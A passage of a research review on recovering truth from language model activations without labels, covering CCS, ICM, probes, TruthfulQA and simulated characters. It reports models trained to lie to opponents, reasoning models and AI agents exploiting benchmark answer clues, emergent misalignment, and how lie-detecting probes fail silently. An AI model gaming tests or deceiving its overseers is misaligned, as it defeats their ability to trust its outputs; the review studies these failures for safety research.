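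The second uses the easy labels to weight an ensemble. If Aᵢ is probe i's AUROC on the easy task, its weight is

wᵢ = exp[(Aᵢ − 0.5) / 0.1] / Σⱼ exp[(Aⱼ − 0.5) / 0.1].

AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen true claim gets a higher score than a randomly chosen false one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking. A probe with an AUROC of 0.9 gets about 55 times the weight of a probe at chance. But if the other 127 probes in an ensemble were all at chance, it would have only 30% of the total weight.

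The easy-to-hard probe and the mixed loss both still picked out political stance on LIAR and toxicity on Civil Comments. Adding more labelled datasets to the number comparisons made little difference in preliminary tests on the maths problems. The easy labels helped more on Ctrl-Z, a dataset of command sequences, some of which download and run malware. When 99% or 100% of the training sequences were safe, the easy-to-hard probe reached an AUROC of 0.87 with the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, and no other method exceeded 0.75. With the 8-billion-parameter version, the probe's AUROC was only 0.67.

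Easy labels also can't separate truth from popular belief. Almost everyone knows that nine is larger than four, so labels for such claims fit both equally well. Jayabahu (2026) studied this ambiguity in *The Truth Was Never Gone* with a simple game. The prompt gives the model a secret value, 0 or 1, and tells it to report the value truthfully to an ally and falsely to an opponent. With allies, the true value and the answer the game calls for are always the same, so a probe trained on those conversations could be tracking either.

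In one model that learned the game through rewards, such a probe had an AUROC for truth of 0.006 on conversations with opponents, which means its ranking was almost perfectly reversed. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000. The second probe had about twice as many training examples, and the secret value was written in the prompt, so finding truth in this game is much easier than finding it in general. Still, the result shows that a probe can fit its labels perfectly without using information in the activations that is needed for the correct answer.

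von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, found the same weakness in larger, instruction-tuned models. One of the probes they tested had trained on labelled facts about cities and Spanish vocabulary. They gave the model a sum and told it to put its answer in square brackets, then compared a correct answer in the wrong brackets with a wrong answer in the right ones. On Llama 3.3 70B, the probe's AUROC for correctness was 0.105, so it mostly preferred the answer that followed the instruction. The researchers then added easy questions on which the model had been told to answer falsely, which made truth and obedience disagree in the training data. A probe trained on this mixture, with some facts about chemical elements as well, scored 1.000. They say this is unsurprising, since they had designed the data to separate the two concepts.

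Labels from the hard task itself can also help when a person can supply them. In *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment*, a person labeled the four questions on which ICM was least confident after a first run, and ICM then ran again with those labels fixed. Accuracy improved substantially for the three personas on which ICM had done worst, with a gain of 33% for the Nigerian persona, but the other personas showed no statistically significant change.

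### Limits of the evidence

Canavan and colleagues tested one small model on the salient-feature datasets, and much stronger base models now exist. A larger model knows more facts and can check more arithmetic, which might make truth easier to find. The improvement on Ctrl-Z from 0.67 to 0.87 is consistent with that, though it is a single comparison. A stronger model will also represent political stance and professors' opinions better, so it is hard to predict which concept would gain more. Letting the model reason before answering could help on the maths problems, where checking a solution takes several steps. The study did not test methods that fine-tune the whole model.

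The unsupervised probes had some help from true labels. Like Burns and colleagues, Canavan and colleagues used the labels to decide which side of each probe meant "true", which can turn an AUROC of 0.3 into 0.7. They also took activations from the layer where CCS worked best on the unmodified maths problems. A developer without labels couldn't do either of these things. Both choices favour the unsupervised probes, so their failures are more convincing and their successes less so.

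Labels from a weaker model might settle which of a CCS probe's two opposite readings to use. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues) describes a method, devised by AI agents, that chooses the reading that agrees with a small model's labels more than half the time. It then trains a larger model mainly on the examples where the probe and the small model agree. On a task of predicting which chat responses people prefer, this closed 93% of the performance gap between the small model and a large model trained on correct labels. The data contained no planted rival feature, and the agents could submit answers for scoring as often as they liked, so the figure is probably optimistic. If the small model shared a popular misconception, its agreement with the probe would reinforce that misconception.

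### Why the failure would be silent

The LIAR results would have looked fine to a developer without an answer key, because a probe that reads political stance can give confident, consistent answers. Comparing the methods would also have been reassuring, since nearly all of them followed the same concept. The developer could not have relied on low confidence as a warning, because the methods were often just as confident about political value judgments as about maths.

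Good results on a standard benchmark are weak evidence that a probe tracks truth if the benchmark has no rival concept as salient as truth. Testing on more data of the same kind doesn't help much either. In one of Jayabahu's experiments, two probes were 100% accurate on new conversations with allies, but when both were tested on the same conversations with opponents, one had an AUROC of 0.080 and the other 0.986.

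Even the people who build a stress test can miss a rival. In a blog post about the same study, *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), Canavan and colleagues attribute poor results on balanced Ctrl-Z data partly to salient features such as answer length. The dataset has another cue, which the paper discloses in an appendix. A weaker model wrote at least one command in 58% of the safe sequences and in none of the malicious ones. A method that only detected the weaker model's commands would have an AUROC of

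0.58 + 0.42 × 0.5 = 0.79,

which is higher than the 0.75 that CCS achieved with the smaller Llama. So some of the apparent success at detecting malware could be success at identifying an author. This isn't a remote possibility. The AI agents in the study by Wen and colleagues worked out how to group coding solutions by the model that wrote them and used the groups to predict which were correct. Their tricks also worked on test data from a different distribution, so that kind of test would not have exposed them.

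Canavan and colleagues are most concerned about uses such as catching AI systems that break the law in ways people wouldn't notice. In these uses, nobody can label a sample of the real cases, and the method's inadequacy "may remain silent until the method fails catastrophically".

A developer could partially check a method without labeled data by running it with a prompt that asks for a suspected rival and comparing the results with those for the intended concept. If asking what is true and asking what most people believe produce the same labels, even on claims where the two should differ, the method is not distinguishing them. This check would have revealed the problem in most of the methods on LIAR. But the developer has to suspect the right rival, and a method could respond to the change of prompt and still be wrong about the truth.

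Stress tests have the same limit. Von Klinski and colleagues examined an earlier probe that, on Gemma 4, passed all three of their tests for known rivals almost perfectly. It then scored 0.171 when they placed true and false answers after the same prompt, which told the model to play a character who would have given the false ones. Some other rival was presumably responsible, but they have not identified it. In the comments on the January post by Shrivastava and colleagues, a reader worried that developers would settle for the smallest fix that passed the latest benchmark. A reply said that a technique solving 90% of the problem would still be worth using, provided it also did so on new stress tests built by other people.

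## Popular misconceptions as the recovered concept

The argument is mainly about mistakes that many people share, although political stance and a professor's opinion are convenient rival concepts to use in an experiment. Its third premise is that shared mistakes are sometimes more salient to a model than the truth. This requires that people make the same mistakes, that those mistakes affect what people write, and that a network trained on the writing represents them more prominently than the correct answers.

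### Judging by what comes to mind

People who judge in the same way tend to make the same mistakes. The availability heuristic means judging how common or likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. (It is unrelated to feature availability, which concerns what a network can extract from its input.) Tversky and Kahneman (1973) introduced the idea in *Availability* and reported ten studies of it. The heuristic usually works, because common things are easier to recall than rare ones, but it can mislead people because other factors also affect memory.

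In one study, 152 people judged whether each of five letters (K, L, N, R and V) appears more often as the first or the third letter of English words. Of these, 105 chose the first position for most of the letters, and the median estimate was that the letters were twice as common there. All five are actually more common in the third position, but words that start with K are easier to think of than words with K as the third letter, such as "bike". In another version of the study, paying people for accuracy made no difference.

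Tversky and Kahneman chose five consonants for which ease of recall and actual frequency give different answers. Only eight consonants are more common in the third position of a word than in the first, so judging by ease gives the right answer for most consonants, and a test on all of them would have made the heuristic look fairly accurate.

Ease of imagining can mislead people too. In another study, 54 people saw two grids of crosses, one with three rows of eight and one with nine rows of two. A path goes from top to bottom through one cross in each row, so both grids have 512 paths (8³ and 2⁹). But 46 people thought the first grid, whose paths are shorter and easier to picture, had more. The median estimates were 40 paths for the first grid and 18 for the second.

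These studies don't show whether people rely on the feeling of ease or on how many examples they produce. In *Ease of Retrieval as Information*, Schwarz, Bless and colleagues (1991) separated the two by asking 40 students for six or twelve examples of their own assertive behaviour, then having them rate their assertiveness out of 10. Students who gave six examples averaged 6.3, and those who gave twelve averaged 5.2. Finding twelve examples was hard, and the students apparently took the difficulty as a sign that they weren't very assertive. The pattern reversed for examples of unassertive behaviour. The combined effect narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, but it was clearer in a second experiment with 158 students.

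### Causes of death

In *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events*, Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues (1978) studied the availability heuristic by comparing people's judgments about causes of death with recorded frequencies. They gave 111 students and 77 members of the League of Women Voters 106 pairs of causes of death and asked which cause in each pair killed more Americans. Strokes killed 85% more people than all accidents combined, but only 20% of the students and 23% of the League members chose strokes. Most students also thought tornadoes killed more people than asthma, which actually killed about 20 times as many.

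The two groups found the same pairs hard, with a correlation of 0.93 between their percentages of correct answers across the 106 pairs. This agreement makes popular belief a possible rival concept. If everyone had made different mistakes, a model would have had no consistent pattern to learn.

Explaining the problem did not help either. The researchers told 30 students that memorable and well-publicised deaths seem more common than they are, and asked them not to let this affect their answers. Of 31 pairs, these students did best on 10, a control group did best on 12, and the students from the first experiment did best on 9.

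Popular belief was still a reasonable guide overall. When Lichtenstein and colleagues asked another 74 students to estimate the yearly deaths from each cause, the average estimates correlated at about 0.9 with the true figures on a logarithmic scale. But the students thought floods killed more people than asthma, when asthma killed nine times as many.

Lichtenstein and colleagues suspected that news coverage led people to overestimate dramatic causes of death. In the local newspaper they surveyed, reports of homicides were 9.6 times as common as reports of suicides, although homicides were 23% less frequent. In *The perception of dramatic risks*, Pachur (2024) reanalysed their data alongside two replications from Germany and Switzerland. In all three countries, the media gave dramatic causes of death far more attention than their frequency justified. But people reliably overestimated these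 causes only in the original study, and the combined data favoured no such bias. Pachur suggests that people think of deaths among those they know and largely discount what they see in the media. The replications were small, with 45 and 85 participants, and the analysis compared rankings, so it could have missed errors that leave the order unchanged.

If Pachur is right, text can be more distorted than the beliefs of the people who read it, because people can also count cases among their acquaintances. A language model can't, so it could learn from text a mistaken emphasis that most people don't share. Elicitation might then recover that emphasis, which is distinct from popular belief.

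### From events to text

*Reporting bias* is the gap between how often things happen and how often people write about them. Gordon and Van Durme (2013), in *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition*, measured it using phrase counts from about a trillion words of web text:

| Phrases compared | Number of mentions | What happens in the world |
|---|---|---|
| "murdered" and "breathed" | 2.8 million and 0.7 million | Everyone breathes all the time |
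| "was late" and "was on time" | 369,000 and 24,000 | Not measured |
| Plane crashes and motorcycle crashes | 604,000 and 269,000 | Per mile, motorcycles crashed about 650 times as often |

They give two reasons. Writers leave out what readers already know, such as the fact that a man has two legs, and they choose subjects that people find interesting.

How often a claim is mentioned is still some guide to its truth. Software that extracts general claims from text found 327 instances of the claim that the Earth may revolve around the Sun, and 126 of the claim that the Sun may revolve around the Earth. Some of those 126 may have come from sentences denying the claim, which the software can misread as supporting it.

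A text predictor has to learn these patterns because it is trained to predict what people write, but it need not represent planes as crashing more often than motorcycles. Text also conveys ordinary facts indirectly. "Both my legs hurt" presupposes that the speaker has two legs, and "I dropped the glass, but it didn't break" suggests that dropped glasses usually break. A model that predicts such sentences well probably represents what is normal, even if writers seldom state it.

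### Where the comparison with human judgment fails

A model judges a claim by computing a probability from fixed weights, not by trying to recall examples. Nothing in that process corresponds to the difficulty Schwarz's students felt when they looked for a twelfth example. Frequent mentions in the training data can affect the weights, so a model may make some of the same errors as people, but the psychological studies are not direct evidence that it will.

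The more important difference is in how people and models learn from text that debunks a myth. An article about why people don't use only 10% of their brains repeats the claim several times while denying it. Each repetition might make the claim more familiar to someone who judges claims by how easily they come to mind. For a text predictor, the words "it is a myth that" help to predict what follows, so the same article teaches the model the claim, that many people believe it, and that it is wrong. Models have also been trained on the official mortality statistics, which most of Lichtenstein's students presumably had not read.

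Warnings may work better on models than on students. Explaining the bias did not help the students, but a prompt that warned against common myths made unsupervised methods more accurate on one of the models that Farquhar and colleagues tested.

The comparison therefore suggests that the danger is greatest for shared mistakes that few people have corrected in writing, and much lower for misconceptions famous enough to have their own encyclopedia entries.

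### TruthfulQA and the models of 2021

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) is the best-known test of whether models repeat popular misconceptions. It has 817 questions in 38 categories, including health, law and superstition. The questions were written to elicit *imitative falsehoods*, which are false answers that are likely under the model's training text. A model can produce these because it has learned that text well, whereas a wrong answer to a long multiplication usually means that it hasn't learned enough.

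The researchers wrote questions that some people would answer wrongly and discarded those that GPT-3 consistently got right, leaving 437. They then used this experience to write 380 more without testing them on the model. An answer counts as truthful if it asserts nothing false, so "No comment" is truthful.

The best model, a version of GPT-3 with a prompt that encouraged truthful answers, was truthful on 58% of the questions. Only 21% of its answers were both truthful and informative. A person with internet access gave truthful answers 94% of the time.

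Larger models were generally less truthful. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 model answered that a mirror is a piece of glass that reflects light, while the largest answered that you will have seven years of bad luck. In the GPT-Neo/J family, the largest model was 17% less truthful than a model one-sixtieth its size.

Three checks suggest that odd wording alone doesn't explain why the larger models did worse. Wording was a concern because the researchers had selected many of the questions for GPT-3's failure to answer them correctly. The GPT-Neo/J models showed the same trend, although the researchers hadn't filtered the questions against them. Paraphrasing the questions made little difference. When the researchers changed one to three words in each question to turn it into ordinary trivia, the larger models did better than the smaller ones.

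This was good evidence that language models in 2021 often output popular misconceptions. It doesn't show whether the misconceptions were more salient inside the models than the truth, because a model can represent the right answer and still predict that a typical writer would give the wrong one.

### Newer models and hidden clues in the answers

The trend has since reversed. *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA* (2025) reports that the most capable models now tend to score highest, and that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, already an old model, was probably close to human performance. Larger base models also seem to do better than smaller ones. However, base models still score well below chat models of similar general ability, so later training accounts for much of the improvement, and an unsupervised method applied to a base model won't benefit from it.

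Test-takers can also score well on the multiple-choice versions of the test by using clues in the answer options. TurnTrout (2025), in *Gaming TruthfulQA*, showed that a simple decision tree could reach 79.6% on the original version without seeing the questions. Several wrong options often paraphrase one another, so the odd one out is often correct. Reasoning models may be especially likely to use such clues. *Reasoning Models Are Test Exploiters* (2026) compared 27 models on 15 benchmarks and found that reasoning models were particularly good at exploiting the answer options.

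The creators responded with a version that pairs one true answer with one false answer. Nearly all models scored higher on it, which the creators take as a sign that models hadn't been exploiting the extra options. The higher scores are weak evidence, since guessing is right 50% of the time with two options and about 20% with five. The close correlation between models' scores on the two versions is more reassuring.

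The new version also contains clues to which answers are true. *Judging by the Cover* (2026) reports that 25% of the true answers in this version open with a negation such as "No", compared with 6% of the false ones. True answers also tend to be longer and more hedged. A simple classifier given six such features, but not the questions, scored 68.9%. In September 2026, only two of the 18 models on one public TruthfulQA leaderboard scored higher, although that leaderboard measures a different task, answering the questions.

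The researchers then had a language model generate 131 new questions about misconceptions with the clues reversed, so that the false answer was the longer, more cautious one, and checked them by hand. A classifier built on a small Llama model and trained with TruthfulQA's correct labels scored only 26.7% on these questions, far worse than guessing. The correct labels had taught it the shortcut of trusting answers that sound like someone correcting a mistake. After training on a cleaned set of 476 pairs, it scored 45.0%.

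### ICM on common misconceptions

The strongest evidence against the third premise comes from ICM's results on TruthfulQA. Wen and colleagues used ICM to obtain labels from a base model without an answer key. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model fine-tuned on these labels reached 90.9% accuracy, compared with 92.0% for correct labels and 81.9% for labels from GPT-4o. If popular misconceptions had been the most predictable concept, ICM should have marked many of them as true. Model size also seemed to help, since ICM did moderately worse than correct labels with the 8-billion-parameter model but nearly matched them with the larger one.

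Shrivastava and colleagues found further support using simpler methods. On TruthfulQA, the base model's most confident answers were significantly more accurate than average. When they fed the model's own answers back to it as examples, each round brought its performance closer to its performance with correct examples. If misconceptions had dominated, we would expect this feedback to strengthen them.

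Lin and colleagues looked for questions that *some* people would get wrong, so TruthfulQA does not compare truth with what most people believe. Few adults believe a false answer such as "You grow watermelons in your stomach". Lin and colleagues didn't survey how many people hold each misconception, and their human test-taker could look up the answers. A method that faithfully returned majority opinion might therefore also score quite well.

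A second rival concept, "this is a well-known myth", fits TruthfulQA even better. In a forum comment, *How does an LLM explain it's unsupervised labelling of TruthfulQA?*, a model described one of the two groups into which it had sorted the answers as factually correct or nuanced, and the other as myths, misconceptions and oversimplifications. This is only one example, and a model's explanation of its own labels may be inaccurate. Still, "false" and "known to be a myth" should agree on nearly every question in TruthfulQA, because Lin and colleagues found a source to support each correct answer. They would disagree about a mistake that almost everyone makes and nobody has yet corrected, because a method that had learned to recognise myths would mark it as true.

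The model could also have seen the benchmark during pretraining. Wen and colleagues can't check Llama's training data, but they note that they changed the format of the questions and that the base model scored only about 60% when prompted without examples. This makes simple memorisation less likely, though the right examples could conceivably elicit memorised answers that a prompt without examples does not.

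### Author gender

ICM was 80% accurate at identifying which of two blog posts a man wrote, while people were 60% accurate. The human simulator, which returns whatever people would guess, should also have scored about 60%. So ICM evidently found something more accurate than human opinion.

This would be stronger evidence if people had a consistent but wrong idea of how men and women write. An accuracy of 60% could also come from people guessing when they didn't know. The annotators did little better than chance on the training examples, and random guesses don't form a coherent concept that a model could recover. This would test shared misconceptions only if the annotators agreed with one another on the pairs they got wrong.

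Shrivastava and colleagues also found that ICM had less room to improve on a simple prompt than the original results suggested. In their tests, a simple prompt with no examples scored about 75%, compared with about 65% in the original results, and adding correct examples raised this only to about 78%. They don't know why their figures differ, but the prompt format may be part of the reason.

### How the consistency check can leak answers

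TruthfulQA lists several answers to each question, and ICM labels each one true or false. Wen and colleagues describe the consistency rule as forbidding two different answers from both being true. According to Shrivastava and colleagues, the rule in use was stronger and required two answers to a question to get the same label if their labels matched in the answer key, and different labels otherwise.

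The benchmark includes several false answers to a question about the biggest city in Europe that doesn't host the national government. Under the rule, the method must label these answers all true or all false, so identifying one as obviously wrong is enough to label the rest correctly. Two cities also can't both be the biggest, so a prompt that labels all the answers true contradicts itself, which may make those labels harder for the model to predict.

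To see how much this could help, suppose that a question has five answers, and that the model judges each one correctly 70% of the time, independently of the others. If the rule shows which answers belong together, there are only two ways to label the whole set, and the model can choose between them by a majority vote. The chance that it chooses correctly is

10(0.7)³(0.3)² + 5(0.7)⁴(0.3) + (0.7)⁵ = 0.84.

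Accuracy rises from 70% to 84%, although the model has no more information about cities than before. These numbers are invented, and ICM doesn't take a simple vote, but the grouping helps it in a similar way.

Leakage probably isn't the main reason for ICM's success. Shrivastava and colleagues say only that it may account for some of the performance. When Wen and colleagues removed the consistency check, results on TruthfulQA were only moderately worse. Enforcing consistency on the base model's first answers, without ICM's search, also performed worse than using correct labels. However, removing the check leaves the contradictory answers in the prompt, so the second clue remains.

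Shrivastava and colleagues also make a broader criticism of the choice of benchmarks, arguing that none of these datasets contains a common feature more salient than the truth, and that testing these methods requires data that capture "the salience of incorrect human beliefs". Canavan and colleagues later built datasets that set truth against political stance and a professor's opinion, but not against a belief that a survey had shown to be popular and wrong. The evidence so far suggests that truth is more salient than *famous* misconceptions in large base models. The third premise remains plausible but largely untested for misconceptions that writers mostly repeat without correcting.

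### Why overall accuracy hides the problem

Suppose that a dataset has 1,000 claims, and that truth and popular belief agree on 900 of them. Three classifiers might then score as follows:

| Classifier | The 900 agreement items | The 100 disagreement items | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows popular belief perfectly | 100% | 0% | 90% |
| Follows truth, with 10% random errors | 90% | 90% | 90% |
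| Follows truth, with 12% random errors | 88% | 88% | 88% |

The first two classifiers have the same overall accuracy, and a developer who chose by accuracy would prefer the first to the third. But the first is wrong on every question where the developer needed something better than popular opinion.

If a share d of the claims are disagreement items and the overall accuracy is A, the accuracy on the disagreement items must be at least

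1 − (1 − A)/d.

The minimum occurs when every error falls on a disagreement item. With A = 90% and d = 10%, the minimum is zero, so the overall score is compatible with every disagreement item being wrong. An accuracy of 99% on the same dataset would guarantee at least 90% on the disagreement items.

What ICM's 91% accuracy on TruthfulQA shows depends on how many of the claims most people get wrong. If most people are wrong about half of the claims, ICM must have been right on at least 82% of those, but if most people are wrong about only a tenth, that minimum falls to 10%. We can't tell which figure applies without a survey of what people believe about each claim.

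It takes very few disagreement items to tell the classifiers apart. On three of them, the first classifier gets every one wrong, while the chance that the second does so is 0.1³, or one in a thousand. The hard part is to find such items and label them correctly when reviewers may share the popular belief. (The surprisingly popular method, which compares people's answers with what they expect others to answer, is one attempt to get around this.)

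For questions with known answers, surveys can supply both the correct answers and the popular ones. Lichtenstein and colleagues asked students which of two causes of death was more common, and recorded the true death rates and the percentage who answered each pair correctly. In at least 19 of the 106 pairs, most students chose the wrong cause. A researcher could give the same pairs to a base model, run an unsupervised method, and see whether its labels matched the death rates or the students' majority answers. Both the death rates and the survey would need updating. A recent model was probably also trained on text about the study, so it may already represent these popular answers as mistakes.

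## Beliefs of simulated characters

A language model could represent all the opinions of the schoolteacher in the first table, even though hardly anyone shares them all. If a novel has introduced her as someone who thinks that old brains can't change, the best prediction of what she will say about ageing is a false statement. A model would predict her lines badly if it didn't use information about who was speaking. What people write in news reports and forum posts also depends on who they are.

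The ideal prediction is a weighted average over everyone who might be speaking. If z stands for a possible author or character,

P(next words | text) = Σ_z P(z | text) × P(next words | text, z).

Suppose the text leaves only two possible speakers, a neuroscientist with probability 70% and the schoolteacher with probability 30%. Asked whether new connections can form in an old brain, the neuroscientist would say "Yes" 95% of the time and the schoolteacher 5% of the time. The model should predict "Yes" with probability 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.68. It need not compute this sum literally, but it needs information about both speakers' answers to get the probability right.

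The *persona selection model*, a 2026 account of how language models behave, gives this process a central role. In Sturgeon and colleagues' summary, models constantly identify the persona that best fits the context, because pretraining teaches them to take on the role of a text's writer. On this account, later training as an assistant makes one helpful persona the default. A base model has no such default, so the prompt has more influence over whose beliefs it expresses.

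### Truthfulness as a trait of authors

*Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (Joshi, Rando and colleagues, 2023) proposed an earlier version of this idea as an explanation of how a model could separate truth from falsehood without truth labels. Joshi and colleagues observe that reliable sources, such as the BBC and the New York Times, agree on many facts and write in a similar style. A model that groups such sources together can predict that a new claim from one of them is likely to be true. Joshi and colleagues call what the group shares a truthful persona.

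One study tested Alpaca, an early instruction-tuned model, on questions from TruthfulQA. Fine-tuning on truthful answers raised the share of truthful answers to unseen questions from 39% to 74%, while fine-tuning on false answers reduced it to 10%. The training and test questions had no facts in common, so the model had apparently learned which kind of author to imitate. Fine-tuning on ordinary trivia questions didn't make its answers more truthful.

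However, Joshi and colleagues note that surface clues in TruthfulQA could explain some of the improvement. On 83 questions about misconceptions from another benchmark, truthful fine-tuning raised the share of truthful answers only from 54% to 59%, which is within the margin of error. Untruthful fine-tuning had a clear effect, lowering the share to 31%.

Joshi and colleagues' arithmetic experiment is more relevant to unsupervised elicitation. They trained a small transformer on equations from several invented agents. Each operator had a correct and an incorrect meaning, so "3 op 2" might equal 5 for one agent and 1 for another. Truthful agents used the correct meaning at least 80% of the time, and untruthful ones at most 20%. They then trained probes on the activations just before the answer to see which answers the network had already computed.

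| Answer the probe had to predict | Accuracy across four agents | Accuracy for an unrelated operation |
|---|---|---|
| The correct one | 92–100% | 45–48% |
| The incorrect one | 79–96% | 24–25% |

The network seems to have computed both answers whichever agent was speaking, then selected the one that matched the agent. If large models work similarly, an unsupervised method has to select one of two complete sets of answers encoded in the same activations. Real text doesn't label each author with a token, though, and the true answer may be easier or harder to compute than the false one.

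### Why consistency doesn't exclude a character

The theorems about CCS show that its loss can't exclude any yes-or-no concept, but a stricter criterion would exclude many. It could also require a method to mark "A and B" as true exactly when it marks both A and B as true. Labels from coin tosses would meet this requirement for a given pair of claims half the time, so they would meet it for 20 separate pairs about one time in a million. The schoolteacher meets it every time if she reasons correctly, no matter how many of her opinions are false.

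This is why Farquhar and colleagues expect the problem to persist in methods with more consistency conditions. A demanding enough test might detect a careless character who contradicts themselves, as real people do, but it wouldn't detect one who reasons well from false premises.

### Alice's opinion of a film

Farquhar and colleagues tested this with a character called Alice, whom the prompt describes as an expert at judging film reviews. Everyone agrees with her and copies her answers. Each review is followed by Alice's opinion, which is chosen at random, so she is right half the time. The question "What do you think?" comes next, and the two halves of the contrast pair end with "I think it is positive" and "I think it is negative".

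With Chinchilla, all the unsupervised methods predicted Alice's opinion accurately but failed to predict the sentiment of the review. CCS probes had split into two groups by starting point with "Banana" and "Shed", but they did not do so here. In a plot of the three leading components, the reviews separated first by Alice's opinion, and then within each group by sentiment. The activations contained both concepts, but Alice's opinion was more prominent.

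Results were broadly similar on questions about a passage and on topic classification. One mention of Alice's opinion was enough to distract the methods on Chinchilla and T5-11B. A single mention was not enough on the instruction-tuned T5-FLAN-XXL, so Farquhar and colleagues repeated the opinion in several wordings, and the methods then usually predicted Alice's opinion there too. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* reports the same test on Mistral-7B, where most standard CCS probes did no better than chance at identifying the sentiment of the reviews. Normalising within clusters improved the probes' average accuracy but helped little when the maths problems included the professor's opinion.

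A probe could get these results without representing any opinion, as Farquhar and colleagues point out in a footnote. It might only detect whether the word Alice uses matches the last word of the text. Let a be +1 if Alice says "positive" and −1 if she says "negative", and let l be +1 or −1 for the last word in the same way. A feature that detects matching words has the value

m = a × l.

The value of m is a in the half of the pair that ends in "positive" and −a in the other half, so the difference between the halves is 2a, which reveals Alice's opinion exactly. To rule out this explanation, researchers could have Alice express her view without the words "positive" or "negative", for example by walking out of the cinema after twenty minutes.

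The wording of the prompt creates another difficulty. If everyone copies Alice, then so does whoever answers "What do you think?", so the right continuation is Alice's opinion, regardless of the review's sentiment. The methods may therefore have correctly identified which ending fits the text, but that would still be a failure for a developer who wanted the sentiment of the reviews.

### Alice and the companies

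The next experiment avoids the matching words because Alice never states an opinion about the item in question. The task is to choose between two topics for a text. In the modified prompt, Alice labels a rock album correctly in the first of three examples and then gives wrong answers for an audio company and a drinks company. According to the prompt, she is an anti-capitalist and always answers wrongly when the topic is a company. Half of the test texts are about companies.

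A probe that follows Alice is wrong on companies and right on all other topics, so its overall accuracy is 50%. Farquhar and colleagues therefore used only the other topics to decide which side of each probe meant "correct", and measured accuracy on companies separately. With Chinchilla, almost half of the CCS probes gave Alice's wrong answers on companies while doing well on the rest. The probes differed only in their random starting points. The top principal component and k-means mostly gave the correct topic, although plots of the activations showed four clusters, divided by both topic and whether the text was about a company.

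The last line of the prompt is "Alice says" followed by one of the choices. If that line is read literally, the probes that returned Alice's wrong answers classified it correctly, and the other probes' outputs did not reflect what the prompt said about her. So this experiment, too, leaves some doubt about which concept should count as the intended one. But it is good evidence that CCS can recover a character's answer that the text never states.

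The other two models did not show the effect. With T5-FLAN-XXL, accuracy was high under both prompts. With T5-11B, CCS scored only about 60% on topics other than companies, even when Alice answered honestly. The probe had probably learned to detect companies instead of choosing the right topic.

### Professor Smith

The TruthfulQA prompts are closest to what a developer might write. Accuracy with Chinchilla improved when the prompt introduced a careful Professor Smith. Farquhar and colleagues took this wording from Lin and colleagues.

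But the same instructions without the professor also helped, so the experiment isn't good evidence that the methods recovered a professor's beliefs. The instructions may have suggested a careful author without naming one, or they may have clarified the task. T5-11B stayed mostly near chance with every prompt.

### Role-playing historical figures

The Alice prompts show that a character's answers can replace the intended ones, but they don't show whether the model represents the truth differently while playing a role. Sturgeon and colleagues studied this with ten historical figures, including Darwin, Marie Curie and Thucydides, and five general types, such as a Victorian spiritualist. They call the false claims described earlier *era-believed* if the character would have accepted them and *era-false* if the character would have rejected them. Darwin's view that the luminiferous aether transmits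 light waves, for example, is era-believed.

The main experiments used Llama 3.3 70B, an instruction-tuned model. The researchers induced each persona in four ways: a descriptive prompt, up to 32 biographical questions and answers, fine-tuning on 300 answers in character, and a longer procedure called character training. Character training uses a written description of the character's worldview, then the character's reflections about itself. For comparison, the researchers fine-tuned other models on bad medical advice to produce emergent misalignment, the spread of malicious answers to unrelated subjects.

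They measured the effect with truth probes trained on labelled statements, scaled so that the average false statement scores 0 and the average true one scores 1. They also had the model assert a false claim and checked whether it stood by the claim when challenged and whether it used the claim in later reasoning.

| Training | Shift of false claims towards "true" | Stood by the claim | Reasoned from the claim |
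|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on answers in character | +0.05 | 14% | 34.5% |
| Character training | +0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | +0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The first two rows cover claims that people of the era believed. In the last row, the shift was measured on claims that deny historical atrocities or praise the people responsible, while the other two figures cover a wider range of false claims. The misaligned models also defended harmless falsehoods at high rates, so part of their behaviour was a general tendency to defend their claims.

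Simple role-play was convincing but changed the truth representation very little. With a descriptive prompt, the model identified itself as the character every time. A judge rated the fine-tuned model's answers 87 out of 100 for staying in character, but the model usually withdrew a false claim when questioned, often while still speaking as the character.

But the roles lowered the scores of the characters' own false beliefs (era-believed claims) less than those of era-false claims. Almost every kind of statement scored lower under a persona, partly because chat formatting shifts all the scores, so only the differences are informative. At one layer, the descriptive prompt reduced the score of era-false claims by 1.88 on the probe's original scale, and that of era-believed claims by only 0.91. After fine-tuning, the reductions were 1.67 and 0.07. Some of this difference may come from historical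 material in general, since biographical facts about the wrong people produced a smaller difference in Llama, though not in the smaller Qwen model.

Prompts and ordinary fine-tuning had no matching effect on truths that the character would have rejected, such as germ theory for someone who lived before it. They didn't lower the model's belief in these truths any more than its belief in truths the character accepted. Character training did so in Llama. Sturgeon and colleagues suggest that ordinary role-play retrieves a character the model already contains, whereas emergent misalignment partly reshapes the model's worldview.

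Other experiments also show that the truth can be read from a model's activations while it answers as someone who is wrong. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) uses models that answer correctly when the prompt mentions Alice and make systematic errors when it mentions Bob. Probes trained to predict Alice's labels on prompts that mention her still predicted her labels on prompts that mention Bob, even though the models' outputs did not match those labels.

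All of these probes were trained with labels. They show that a researcher who knows some correct answers can often find truth in the activations, but not that a method without labels would find it. Sturgeon and colleagues also found evidence of another feature that such a method might find instead. A probe trained to separate era-believed from era-false claims was 95% accurate, and its direction was almost perpendicular to the truth probe's. The model may therefore represent truth separately from what people of an era would accept. But a language model wrote the two sets of claims from different instructions, so the probe could have detected something simpler, such as a difference in wording between superseded theories and invented falsehoods.

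Their data would allow a direct test. For each character, the data include 120 claims of each of four kinds (true and accepted, true and rejected, false and accepted, and false and rejected), so truth and the character's beliefs are uncorrelated. A researcher could prompt a model to play Darwin, run CCS or ICM on the 480 claims, and compare the labels with both the truth and Darwin's beliefs. One weakness is that the true claims a character rejected differ in topic from the claims it accepted.

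### Conversations that reverse the probe

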